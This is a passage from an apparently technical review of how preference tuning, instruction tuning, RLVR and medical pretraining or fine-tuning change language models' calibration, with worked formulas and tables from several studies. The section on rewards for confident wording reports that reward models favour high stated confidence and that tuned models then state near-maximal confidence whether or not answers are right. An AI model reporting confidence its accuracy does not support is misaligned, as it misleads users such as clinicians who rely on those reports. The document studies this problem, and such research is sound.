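Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The tuned probability of an answer is therefore its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The true frequencies of correct answers now affect the tuned probability only through the reference model and the reward.

Suppose the reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the top option is right 60% of the time on such questions. The reward is 1 for the top option and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the top option's 0.6 by e², about 7.39, which gives 4.43 out of a new total of 4.83, or a probability of 0.92. The model still chooses the same option, so accuracy stays at 60%, but the overconfidence gap rises from 0 to +0.32.

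The same reward would raise the top option's probability to only 0.65 with β at 5, but to more than 0.999 with β at 0.1.

Rewarding correct answers has a milder version of the same effect. If the questions are indistinguishable, the average reward for each option is how often it is right: 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the formula then gives the top option a probability of 0.79, which is still 0.19 too high.

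### When one temperature can undo the change

Some of these changes are easier to reverse than others. Suppose the reward is proportional to the reference model's own log-probability, r = c · log π_ref. The tuned model is then

π\* ∝ π_ref^(1 + c/β)

which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1 / (1 + c/β), a temperature below 1. If c equals β, T is 0.5, and the four options move from 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to about 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. Applying a temperature of 2 afterwards restores the original probabilities, on this question and on every other.

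A fixed bonus for the top option adds the same amount to that option's log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) on every question, while temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature when there are two options. The table shows what happens to two such questions with a reward of 1 and β at 0.5.

| Confidence before | Log-odds before | Confidence after | Log-odds after | Temperature that restores it |
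|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 2.41 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.985 | 4.20 | 1.9 |

No single temperature works for both questions. A temperature of 1.9 leaves confidence on the first at 0.78, and 5.9 lowers confidence on the second to 0.67. A developer who knew about the bonus could recover both original confidences by subtracting 2 from the log-odds of the top option. The bonus does not change AUROC. A reward that varied between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness would do more lasting harm, because it would change the order of the confidences.

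In real models, only part of the calibration error seems to behave like the effect of a lowered temperature. Xiao and colleagues fitted a single temperature to each of four tuned models and tested them on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and an elementary science set. ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11. Some of the remaining error could date from before preference tuning.

### Six base models and their chat versions

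Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report the most direct recent measurements in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open models, each released in both base and chat versions, on MMLU questions in three set-ups: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. They measured confidence as the probability of the option letter.

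| Model | Accuracy (%): base | Tuned | Tuned, with template | ECE: base | Tuned | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
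| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. The Brier score also got worse at both steps, by 0.065 and 0.015, even though higher accuracy tends to improve it. If the models were overconfident both before and after tuning, their mean confidence must have risen by about 17 points with tuning.

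Earlier studies had usually tested chat models only with the chat template, which left open whether the template itself caused the overconfidence. Here, the comparison with plain prompts shows that the template explains only a small part of it. The template raised ECE in all six models, but by only 0.002 in Qwen3 4B.

The harm to calibration varies widely between models. Without the template, ECE rose by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B. The paper uses "instruction tuning" to mean everything developers did between the base model and the release, which may include several stages. These results therefore can't separate the effects of supervised instruction tuning from those of preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

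Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but the figures look like the ordinary ECE of the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B's figure is 0.42, almost exactly its error rate. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have an ordinary ECE of 0.42 and an all-option ECE of about 0.21.

The sample also seems small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. An average rise of 13 points is too large to be sampling error, but small differences between individual models may be due to it.

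MMLU includes the six medical subjects that clinical researchers often use, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report results for them separately. The closest medical evidence on matched model families is Oh and Hwang's older finding that tuning worsened option-letter calibration on MedMCQA.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were, using three methods: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The tuned models had a higher average ECE than the base models with all three methods.

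The researchers then tested whether it matters who gives the answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message. They did this with each of the four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have picked.

The models were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. This is the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one written for good reason.

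This suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's in a new prompt and ask the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no training or access to the model's weights. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Set-up | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
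| Tuned, answer shown as the model's | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, answer shown as the user's | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The repair lowers ECE below that of the base models when confidence is expressed in phrases. It recovers most of the lost calibration when confidence is expressed in percentages, and about half when it is measured with P(True). Even after the repair, the percentages have an ECE of 0.43, which is far too high to take them literally.

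The improvement may also be smaller in practice. The researchers asked about every option, so three of every four answers in this test are wrong, and any change that lowers all of these inflated confidences will tend to reduce ECE. A clinician would normally ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right far more often. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the repair helps to tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes the model less confident in everything.

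The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, and the other asks about "the answer", which could explain some of the effect.

The effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. On a version of MMLU without options, ECE was higher for the model's own answers by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, depending on the reading. It was also higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. But on GSM8K the difference was 0.02 or less for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed the same pattern on MMLU.

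GSM8K has no medical content. Some TruthfulQA questions concern health misconceptions, but the researchers don't report results for them separately. The repair still needs a test on clinical questions, preferably one that uses only the answers a model actually gives.

### Supervised instruction tuning on its own

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied only instruction tuning to three base models, so each tuned model can be compared directly with its base. They used public instruction sets, mostly in widely used languages, and tested the models on translated MMLU-style exams in 29 and 42 languages.

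The table shows ECE averaged over languages. OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are two of the instruction sets. GlobalMMLU has four options per question, and MMLU-ProX has up to ten.

| Model and test | Base | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
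| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

Huang and colleagues report that calibration worsened after tuning in every language, and on GlobalMMLU the average ECE rose for all three models. On MMLU-ProX, however, Mistral's ECE fell while its accuracy rose from 24% to between 28% and 31%. So supervised instruction tuning usually, but not always, raised ECE in these tests.

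Languages missing from the tuning data give the clearest evidence of how tuning raises confidence. In Yoruba, the model's confidence on GlobalMMLU rose after tuning while its accuracy stayed the same. The model had apparently learned to answer more decisively, and this carried over to a language in which it had learned nothing new. A hospital that uses a tuned model in a less common language could therefore see higher confidence without better accuracy. These tests have no separate results for medical questions, so the size of the effect on those questions is unknown.

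For Mistral and Llama, the rises on GlobalMMLU are between 0.01 and 0.05, well below the average of 0.13 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for complete post-training. This would be consistent with the later stages of post-training having a larger effect, though the models, languages and methods of measuring confidence all differ. Huang and colleagues used a per-token score, which can make a model look much less confident.

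Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version that had supervised instruction tuning and a version that had DPO on top of that. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the log-loss argument, because supervised tuning still minimises log loss on its example answers and DPO has a different objective. But Gemma 2 2B's jump from 0.051 to 0.317 shows that supervised tuning can seriously harm calibration by itself. Minimising log loss encourages calibrated probabilities on text like the tuning data, and an exam question in another language may be quite unlike that text.

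### Rewards for confident wording

Under the policy formula, tuning amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher rewards for stated confidence itself. They took pairs of answers that people had marked as better and worse, and attached random confidence scores from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a score of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3, even when the answer was one that people had rejected.

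Suppose that before tuning, a model is equally likely to write "confidence 9" or "confidence 5" after an answer, and that the reward is 1 point higher for 9. With β at 0.5, the formula implies that the tuned model will write 9 about 88% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

Leng and colleagues saw models move in that direction when they compared two released pairs before and after preference tuning, one trained with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and one with DPO. On everyday reasoning questions, the models stated a range of confidences before tuning and mostly values near the top of the scale afterward. In the researchers' own training runs on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, standard PPO generally improved accuracy across six test sets but increased ECE and lowered AUROC, so stated confidence also became less useful for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.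 One of the six test sets combined MMLU's professional subjects, which include medicine, but the researchers don't report results for each subject.

These standard runs used no prompts that asked for a confidence score, so the preference for high scores must have developed indirectly, perhaps because people who compare answers tend to like confident ones. A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the reward is responsible. With the same prompts, training against a reward model corrected for this bias gave better calibration than training against the original.

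### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for option probabilities rather than written confidence. In what they call preference collapse, a tuned model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the share of people who preferred it.

DPO shows how this can happen even when the preference data are accurate. It rearranges the policy formula so that the reward becomes β · log(π / π_ref), plus a constant for each prompt, and fits that quantity to people's choices. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model considers the two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest when

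π(A) / π(B) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

When β is 1, A gets 70% of the model's combined probability for the two answers, the same as the share of people who prefer it. That rises to 84% when β is 0.5 and to 99.98% when β is 0.1, so a small β makes the model nearly certain of an answer that people only moderately prefer.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, right or wrong. The overconfidence they measured is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test the link directly, for example by varying β and measuring calibration on the same questions.

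They also call the problem universal, but their selection of models doesn't support that. They chose four models partly because they had notably poor calibration, and passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B chat model because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The paper calls one of the four, Vicuna, an RLHF model, but the appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Vicuna's ECE of 0.14 may therefore be another case of overconfidence after supervised tuning alone.

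### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Further tuning can improve the calibration of a model that is already overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues from Amazon's AI laboratories, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the same Qwen3 models, which had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper calls them base models, but they seem to be the standard releases, which had already been post-trained.

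Both methods used 500 training examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning minimised log loss on the correct option letter. RLVR let the model reason first and rewarded a correct final letter. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

| Qwen3 size | Accuracy (%): start | Supervised | RLVR | ECE: start | Supervised | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
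| 4B | 77.0 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| 8B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it left the models extremely overconfident, with most confidences close to 1. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly only because they answered more questions correctly. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 6.2 points and ECE fell by 5.5, so mean confidence hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the same model's mean confidence by about 21 points and raised its accuracy by 1.1. The better calibration from supervised fine-tuning also extended to test sets the models had not trained on, including one on unsafe requests.

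In the smallest model's RLVR run, penalizing movement away from the starting model lowered ECE only from 0.244 to 0.231. This makes sense given the policy formula, because staying close to the starting model preserves calibration only if that model was calibrated.

Yaldiz and colleagues traced the extreme confidence to the reasoning text. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models, and in at least 94% of them the final answer had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched its answer more than 92% of the time and was still almost certain. The model copies its answer letter from the conclusion in the reasoning, so the letter's probability measures only how clearly the reasoning indicates that letter.

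That finding also weakens the comparison between the training methods. The supervised models answered directly, while the RLVR models reasoned first, so the two kinds of confidence don't measure the same thing. A fairer test would have both answer in the same format, or measure how often repeated runs of the RLVR model agree. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which probably makes all the figures a little too favourable. They didn't test the models on medical questions.

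Still, the supervised result shows that tuning does not always harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues began with well-calibrated base models, whose calibration had a lot of room to worsen, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues began with models that were nearly always certain. The training target also matters. General instruction tuning spreads its loss over long answers of many kinds, so little of that loss depends directly on the probability of an option letter. Supervised fine-tuning on questions with short answers applies log loss to that letter, which penalises the model each time it is confidently wrong.

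Yaldiz and colleagues expect RLVR to worsen the calibration of a model that starts out calibrated, because a reward for correctness alone favours certainty, but they did not test this.

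## Further pretraining on medical text

Continued pretraining trains a model on next-token prediction again, with the same log loss, but on text from one field. When that text is research papers, which contain few exam questions, any change in calibration on a medical exam is a side effect of learning to predict the papers.

### What the extra training can change

Pretraining on medical papers may teach the model medical facts, which would raise the score of the right option on some questions, but that gain is far from assured. Jeong and Garg (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties.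 Jeong (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison to ten models and to supervised fine-tuning, and found much the same result. Both papers are about accuracy rather than confidence.

Further pretraining also makes medical wording more probable, whether or not it answers the question. This matters when an evaluator scores the answer text. Suppose a four-token disease name has a summed log-probability of −9 and a one-token alternative has −8, so the longer name gets 27% of the probability the two share. If training adds 0.5 to the log-probability of every medical token, the scores become −7 and −7.5, and the longer name gets 62% even though the model has learned nothing about the patient. Scoring option letters instead avoids most of this problem because the letters aren't medical words.

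The new training may also undo some of the sharpening left by earlier instruction tuning, though nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised ECE by 0.13 on average. If a developer then trains the tuned model on plain papers, nothing in the new objective keeps its probability concentrated on one answer, and the scores of the answer letters may drift closer together. Shrinking an option's log-odds by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6, would lower its probability from 0.88 to 0.83.

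If the hypothesis is right, mean confidence should fall, but the ranking of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, should barely change. The effect should also be much smaller in a model such as Meditron, which was trained from a base model with little sharpening to undo.

BioMistral's parent model, Mistral 0.1 Instruct, had plenty of room for better calibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) lists it among three models with substantially worse calibration than most others on nearly every measure used for one question set.

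### BioMistral's training and accuracy

BioMistral and its parent, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, are the closest thing to a matched pair for this stage, though both are old and weak by current standards. Labrak and colleagues trained the parent on 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of open-access medical papers. The tokens came from about 1.47 million documents, 98.75% of them in English. They aimed for one and a half passes through the text within a 20-hour limit on 32 graphics processors. Each update covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the run took only around 2,100 updates.

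They then tested both models on ten English question sets, with three worked examples in each prompt, and read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows accuracy averaged over three random selections of the worked examples.

| Task | Parent (%) | BioMistral (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 57.0 | 60.9 | +3.9 |
| Medical genetics | 56.7 | 61.7 | +5.0 |
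| Anatomy | 46.9 | 49.6 | +2.7 |
| Professional medicine | 51.0 | 55.1 | +4.1 |
| College biology | 58.6 | 56.9 | −1.7 |
| College medicine | 50.1 | 55.5 | +5.4 |
| MedQA, four options | 42.3 | 44.4 | +2.1 |
| MedQA, five options | 34.5 | 37.4 | +2.9 |
| PubMedQA | 72.2 | 37.6 | −34.6 |
| MedMCQA | 42.8 | 43.9 | +1.1 |
| Average | 51.2 | 50.3 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose on eight of the ten tasks, but the average fell because PubMedQA collapsed. Without PubMedQA, the average rises from 48.9% to 51.7%.

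Training on PubMed Central surprisingly ruined BioMistral's performance on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed abstracts. Labrak and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between "yes", "no" and "maybe" answers caused this. Their other results also suggest that the model's preference among the three answers was unstable, not that it had lost knowledge. When they compressed BioMistral's weights to 4 bits, its PubMedQA accuracy was about 62% with one method and 22% with another. After supervised fine-tuning on each task's training questions, BioMistral reached 77.5% on PubMedQA, slightly above its parent's 75.7% after the same fine-tuning.

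### Calibration in seven translated languages

Labrak and colleagues measured calibration on versions of the ten tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated into seven languages. They computed ECE for each task and averaged it over the tasks. The last column of the table below is a reconstruction.

| Language | ECE: parent | ECE: BioMistral | Change in ECE | Approximate change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
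| Arabic | 0.166 | 0.139 | −0.027 | −0.2 |
| Chinese | 0.181 | 0.197 | +0.016 | 0.0 |
| French | 0.168 | 0.135 | −0.033 | +2.5 |
| German | 0.180 | 0.152 | −0.028 | +1.8 |
| Portuguese | 0.166 | 0.152 | −0.014 | +1.5 |
| Russian | 0.176 | 0.152 | −0.024 | +2.5 |
| Spanish | 0.167 | 0.140 | −0.027 | +0.7 |
| Average | 0.172 | 0.152 | −0.020 | +1.2 |

The reconstruction is necessary because the published accuracies for the open models appear to be running averages. MedAlpaca, another medical model in the comparison, has a PubMedQA score of 16.3 ± 1.8 in Arabic, 31.4 ± 15.2 in Chinese and 39.1 ± 16.5 in French. The spread grows as it would if each row pooled its language with those listed above it. In that case the Spanish row, which comes last, is the average over all seven languages, and subtraction recovers the accuracy for each one. The ECE figures don't fit this pattern. If they were running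 averages, BioMistral's ECE would be about 0.26 for Chinese alone and 0.01 for French alone.

ECE fell in six languages and rose in Chinese. The paper's text nevertheless says that calibration improved in all languages, then mentions the loss in Chinese in the same sentence. It also lists English among the languages with the largest gains, but neither the main table nor the appendix includes an English ECE.

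The English calibration figure could well have been bad. BioMistral's PubMedQA accuracy fell 34.6 points below its parent's in English but stayed within about a point of it in translation, so the translated results don't reflect the drop. If the parent was already overconfident on the English version and mean confidence stayed the same, PubMedQA alone would add about 0.035 to the ten-task average calibration error, which is more than the largest improvement in any translated language.

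More than half of the average improvement in ECE may reflect more accurate answers. If both models were overconfident in every bin, ECE would equal mean confidence minus accuracy. A 2.0-point fall in ECE with a 1.2-point rise in accuracy would then mean that confidence fell by about 0.7 points, after rounding. In Portuguese and Russian, the gain in accuracy would explain the whole improvement. In Arabic it would explain none of it, so confidence must have fallen, as the sharpening hypothesis predicts. In Chinese, ECE rose and accuracy did not change.

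So the BioMistral results support the hypothesis only weakly. The paper doesn't report mean confidence or AUROC, which would help settle the matter, and it gives no intervals for ECE. The seven languages also aren't independent tests, since they share the same two models and the same questions.

The prompt also complicates the comparison. The published template contains no chat markup, so Labrak and colleagues tested the parent outside the format it was tuned for, whereas BioMistral's further pretraining was all on plain text. The parent might have looked even more overconfident with the markup. Rasmussen and Qin compared BioMistral with a later Mistral Instruct model and found that BioMistral's calibration also depends heavily on the scoring rule.

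### Averaging BioMistral with its parent

Two models with the same architecture and a shared ancestor can be combined by averaging their weights, with no further training. Labrak and colleagues tried three ways of merging BioMistral with its parent in equal parts:

- SLERP moves along an arc between the two sets of weights. Halfway along, the result is (w₁ + w₂) / (2 cos(θ/2)), where θ is the angle between them. After so short a training run the angle is probably small, which makes this almost a plain average.
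- TIES works on the differences from the common ancestor. It keeps only some of them and resolves conflicts between positive and negative changes.
- DARE sets a random share of the differences to zero and scales up the rest.

The table lists PubMedQA separately from the other English tasks because much of the gain in average accuracy comes from reversing the collapse there. The ECE column shows the average across the seven translated languages.

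| Model | PubMedQA (%) | Other nine tasks (%) | ECE in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 72.2 | 48.9 | 0.172 |
| BioMistral | 37.6 | 51.7 | 0.152 |
| SLERP | 68.1 | 54.0 | 0.155 |
| DARE | 70.0 | 52.9 | 0.171 |
| TIES | 44.3 | 51.9 | 0.174 |

All three merged models were more accurate on average than BioMistral, and SLERP was the most accurate. Labrak and colleagues conclude that merging tends to worsen calibration, which is true in most languages, but the size of the loss varies a lot. SLERP's ECE was 0.001 to 0.014 higher than BioMistral's in six languages, and lower than both BioMistral's and the parent model's in Chinese. SLERP kept most of BioMistral's calibration improvement over the parent, while DARE and TIES lost all or nearly all of it.

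SLERP looks worthwhile on these figures. It worsens ECE by 0.003 on average but raises English accuracy by 5.1 points, about three of which come from PubMedQA. A developer would still want to see its ECE on the English questions.

### Weak models with low ECE

BioMistral and its parent have the highest accuracy on the translated questions in the next table, but the worst calibration. Labrak and colleagues measured four other medical models of similar size, all descended from LLaMA or Llama-2. Across languages, ECE ranged from 0.043 to 0.078 for MedAlpaca, a conversational model, and from 0.043 to 0.053 for BioMedGPT.

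| Model | Accuracy, English (%) | Accuracy, translated (%) | ECE, translated | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 50.3 | 40.4 | 0.152 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 51.2 | 39.1 | 0.172 | 0.56 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 45.7 | 34.5 | 0.048 | 0.39 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 45.4 | 33.2 | 0.054 | 0.39 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.2 | 29.8 | 0.090 | 0.39 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 27.8 | 26.7 | 0.134 | 0.40 |

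The last column adds ECE to accuracy to give an upper limit on average confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than ECE. For BioMedGPT, that limit is 0.345 + 0.048, or about 0.39. Random guessing would score about 25% on these tasks, so BioMedGPT typically spreads its probability fairly evenly across the answers, and its accuracy in translation isn't far above guessing either. Its ECE is low because its confidence and accuracy are both low and therefore close to each other.

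Suppose a weak model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.31 and each of the other three 0.23, and is right 31% of the time. A strong model gives its choice 0.75, splits the rest equally, and is right 60% of the time. The strong model is more accurate but overconfident by 15 percentage points, while the weak model's confidence matches its accuracy.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
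| Accuracy | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of the chosen answer | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Log loss on the correct option | 1.38 | 1.17 |

The weak model has a perfect ECE, and its Brier score is better than the strong model's because it is easier to predict whether an answer is correct when it is usually wrong than when it is right 60% of the time. The strong model has a better log loss on the correct option, where the weak model's value is close to the 1.39 that equal probabilities would give.

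Real tests also show that a less accurate model can be better calibrated. Using one of their prompts and per-token scoring, Rasmussen and Qin measured an ECE of 0.055 for the Mistral 7B base model on sorting sentences from medical abstracts. The model was right 30.4% of the time, less than the 33.5% it would have scored by always naming the most common class. In the same test, BioMistral was right 63.5% of the time and had a better log loss (1.21 against 1.51), but its ECE was 0.259. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern outside medicine. On questions about cause and effect, the worst-performing models had the best calibration, including a 7-billion-parameter Pythia base model whose probabilities were close to uniform.

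Flat probabilities also reduce the effect of chance on ECE. On the 173 questions in college medicine, a perfectly calibrated model with 30% accuracy and all its answers in one bin would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 by chance. If its confidences were spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, the chance error would be about 0.07, because each bin would hold only about 20 answers. Six of the ten tasks in the average have fewer than 300 questions, so this effect may explain part of the difference between the Mistral and LLaMA families.

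Low accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE). PMC-LLaMA scored barely above guessing and still had an ECE of 0.134, so its confidence must have been too high for its accuracy.

None of these figures shows how medical training affected the LLaMA family, because Labrak and colleagues didn't measure the LLaMA and Llama-2 parent models, and they suggest that the two families may have started from different levels of calibration. Flat probabilities could have come from the parent models, medical training or poor handling of the translated prompts.

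### Evidence from other models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a newer language model's calibration just before and just after continued pretraining on medical text. The closest studies either omit the parent model or examine something else.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, come closest. They built 3,000 true-or-false statements from a large medical terminology database and plotted calibration curves for two medical models built on Llama 2, Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B. Both were better calibrated than the general open models. Me-LLaMA's curve followed the ideal line closely at confidences above 0.5, while Meditron was overconfident between 0.4 and 0.8.

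Unlike in the BioMistral comparison, the better-calibrated models here were also more accurate, at 82% and 83%, while the Llama 3 models averaged 68%. A model that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the test has three false statements for every true one. Li and colleagues gave no ECE figures and didn't test the Llama 2 parents, so the models compared differ in family, size and training history at once.

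Older classifiers allow a more direct comparison of general and biomedical pretraining. In *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) built English and French medical text classifiers on general and biomedical encoders (networks that read text but don't generate it), and concluded that the task mattered much more than whether the encoder was biomedical. For medical images, *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pretraining on images from the right field usually gave lower ECE, and that temperature scaling didn't consistently close the gap between models. But an image classifier has no instruction tuning to undo, so this result can't support the sharpening hypothesis.

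*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (2025) studies language models that keep learning new fields, but it tests them on general trivia. It uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. The basic method fell short of its target rate when most test questions were hard and exceeded it when most were easy. A hospital that sets a confidence threshold using one mix of cases could have the same problem with a different mix.

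The newest medical result, from *MedJev* (2026), shows that good calibration on exams may not carry over to clinical predictions. The model's ECE was 0.039 on MedQA but 0.286 when it estimated the risk of death in hospital. Its average predicted risk was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. *MedJev* attributes the model's calibration advantage over a comparison model to what it calls "System-One training", so the result provides little evidence about the effect of continued pretraining.

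A proper test of the sharpening hypothesis would train a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same medical papers. If the hypothesis is right, confidence should fall mainly in the instruction-tuned model. A third run would train the instruction-tuned model on an equal amount of general text. If that lowered confidence just as much, the medical content would not be the cause. Olmo 3 would be a suitable starting point because its developers released the model after each training stage. Judging by the BioMistral run, each run could take less than a day on 32 processors.

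## Fine-tuning on medical questions and answers

Medical fine-tuning trains a model on medical questions and their answers. When the answers are option letters, every update directly changes the probabilities that evaluators use as a measure of confidence, whereas further pretraining on papers changes them only indirectly. How fine-tuning affects calibration depends largely on how often the model sees the same questions and on what the training answers contain.

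### Why repeated passes raise confidence

Suppose a model gives each option a score zₖ, which the softmax turns into a probability pₖ. If the correct option is c, the cross-entropy loss for the question is

L = −log p_c

and its gradient is the probability minus the label:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Each update moves the scores against the gradient, so the correct option's score rises in proportion to 1 − p_c. That push is 0.4 when the correct option has a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 when it has 0.99. The push weakens but never reaches zero, so the model can always lower its loss on a training question by becoming more certain of the answer.

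On questions that the model can't tell apart, the pushes balance. If its preferred option has probability p and is correct on 7 of 10 such questions, the average gradient on that option's score is

0.7(p − 1) + 0.3p = p − 0.7

which is zero at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. During a single pass over a large set, every question is new when the model meets it, so the loss falls only if the model gets better at predicting unseen answers. Such training can improve calibration on similar questions.

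The balance breaks down when the model sees the same questions again. It can learn to recognise each one by some detail, such as a patient's age or an unusual laboratory value. The loss for each question then has its own minimum, where the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 1. MedQA has 10,178 training questions, so a pass takes only 318 updates with 32 questions per update. Somers and Kim point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification* that repeated exposure to a fact makes the model more confident without making the fact more correct.

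Some of this confidence carries over to new questions. Once the model gets the training questions right, it can lower the loss further by widening the gaps between option scores on all questions, including new ones. The table shows the effect of doubling the gap on two-option questions for a model that gets every training question right but only 70% of new ones.

| | Score difference of 2 | Score difference of 4 |
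|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, training questions | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy, new questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence gap, new questions | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Log loss, new questions | 0.73 | 1.22 |

A developer who tracks only accuracy would see no change, but log loss on held-out questions would reveal the damage to calibration. Some researchers modify the training itself. Abumelha, for example, took a model that extracts information from clinical text and added a fine-tuning phase that regularises its confidence.

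### Questions the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy and confidence during fine-tuning. They sampled several answers from Llama 3 8B to find which training questions it could already answer. They fine-tuned it on sets of equal size that ranged from entirely unknown questions to entirely known ones. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose.

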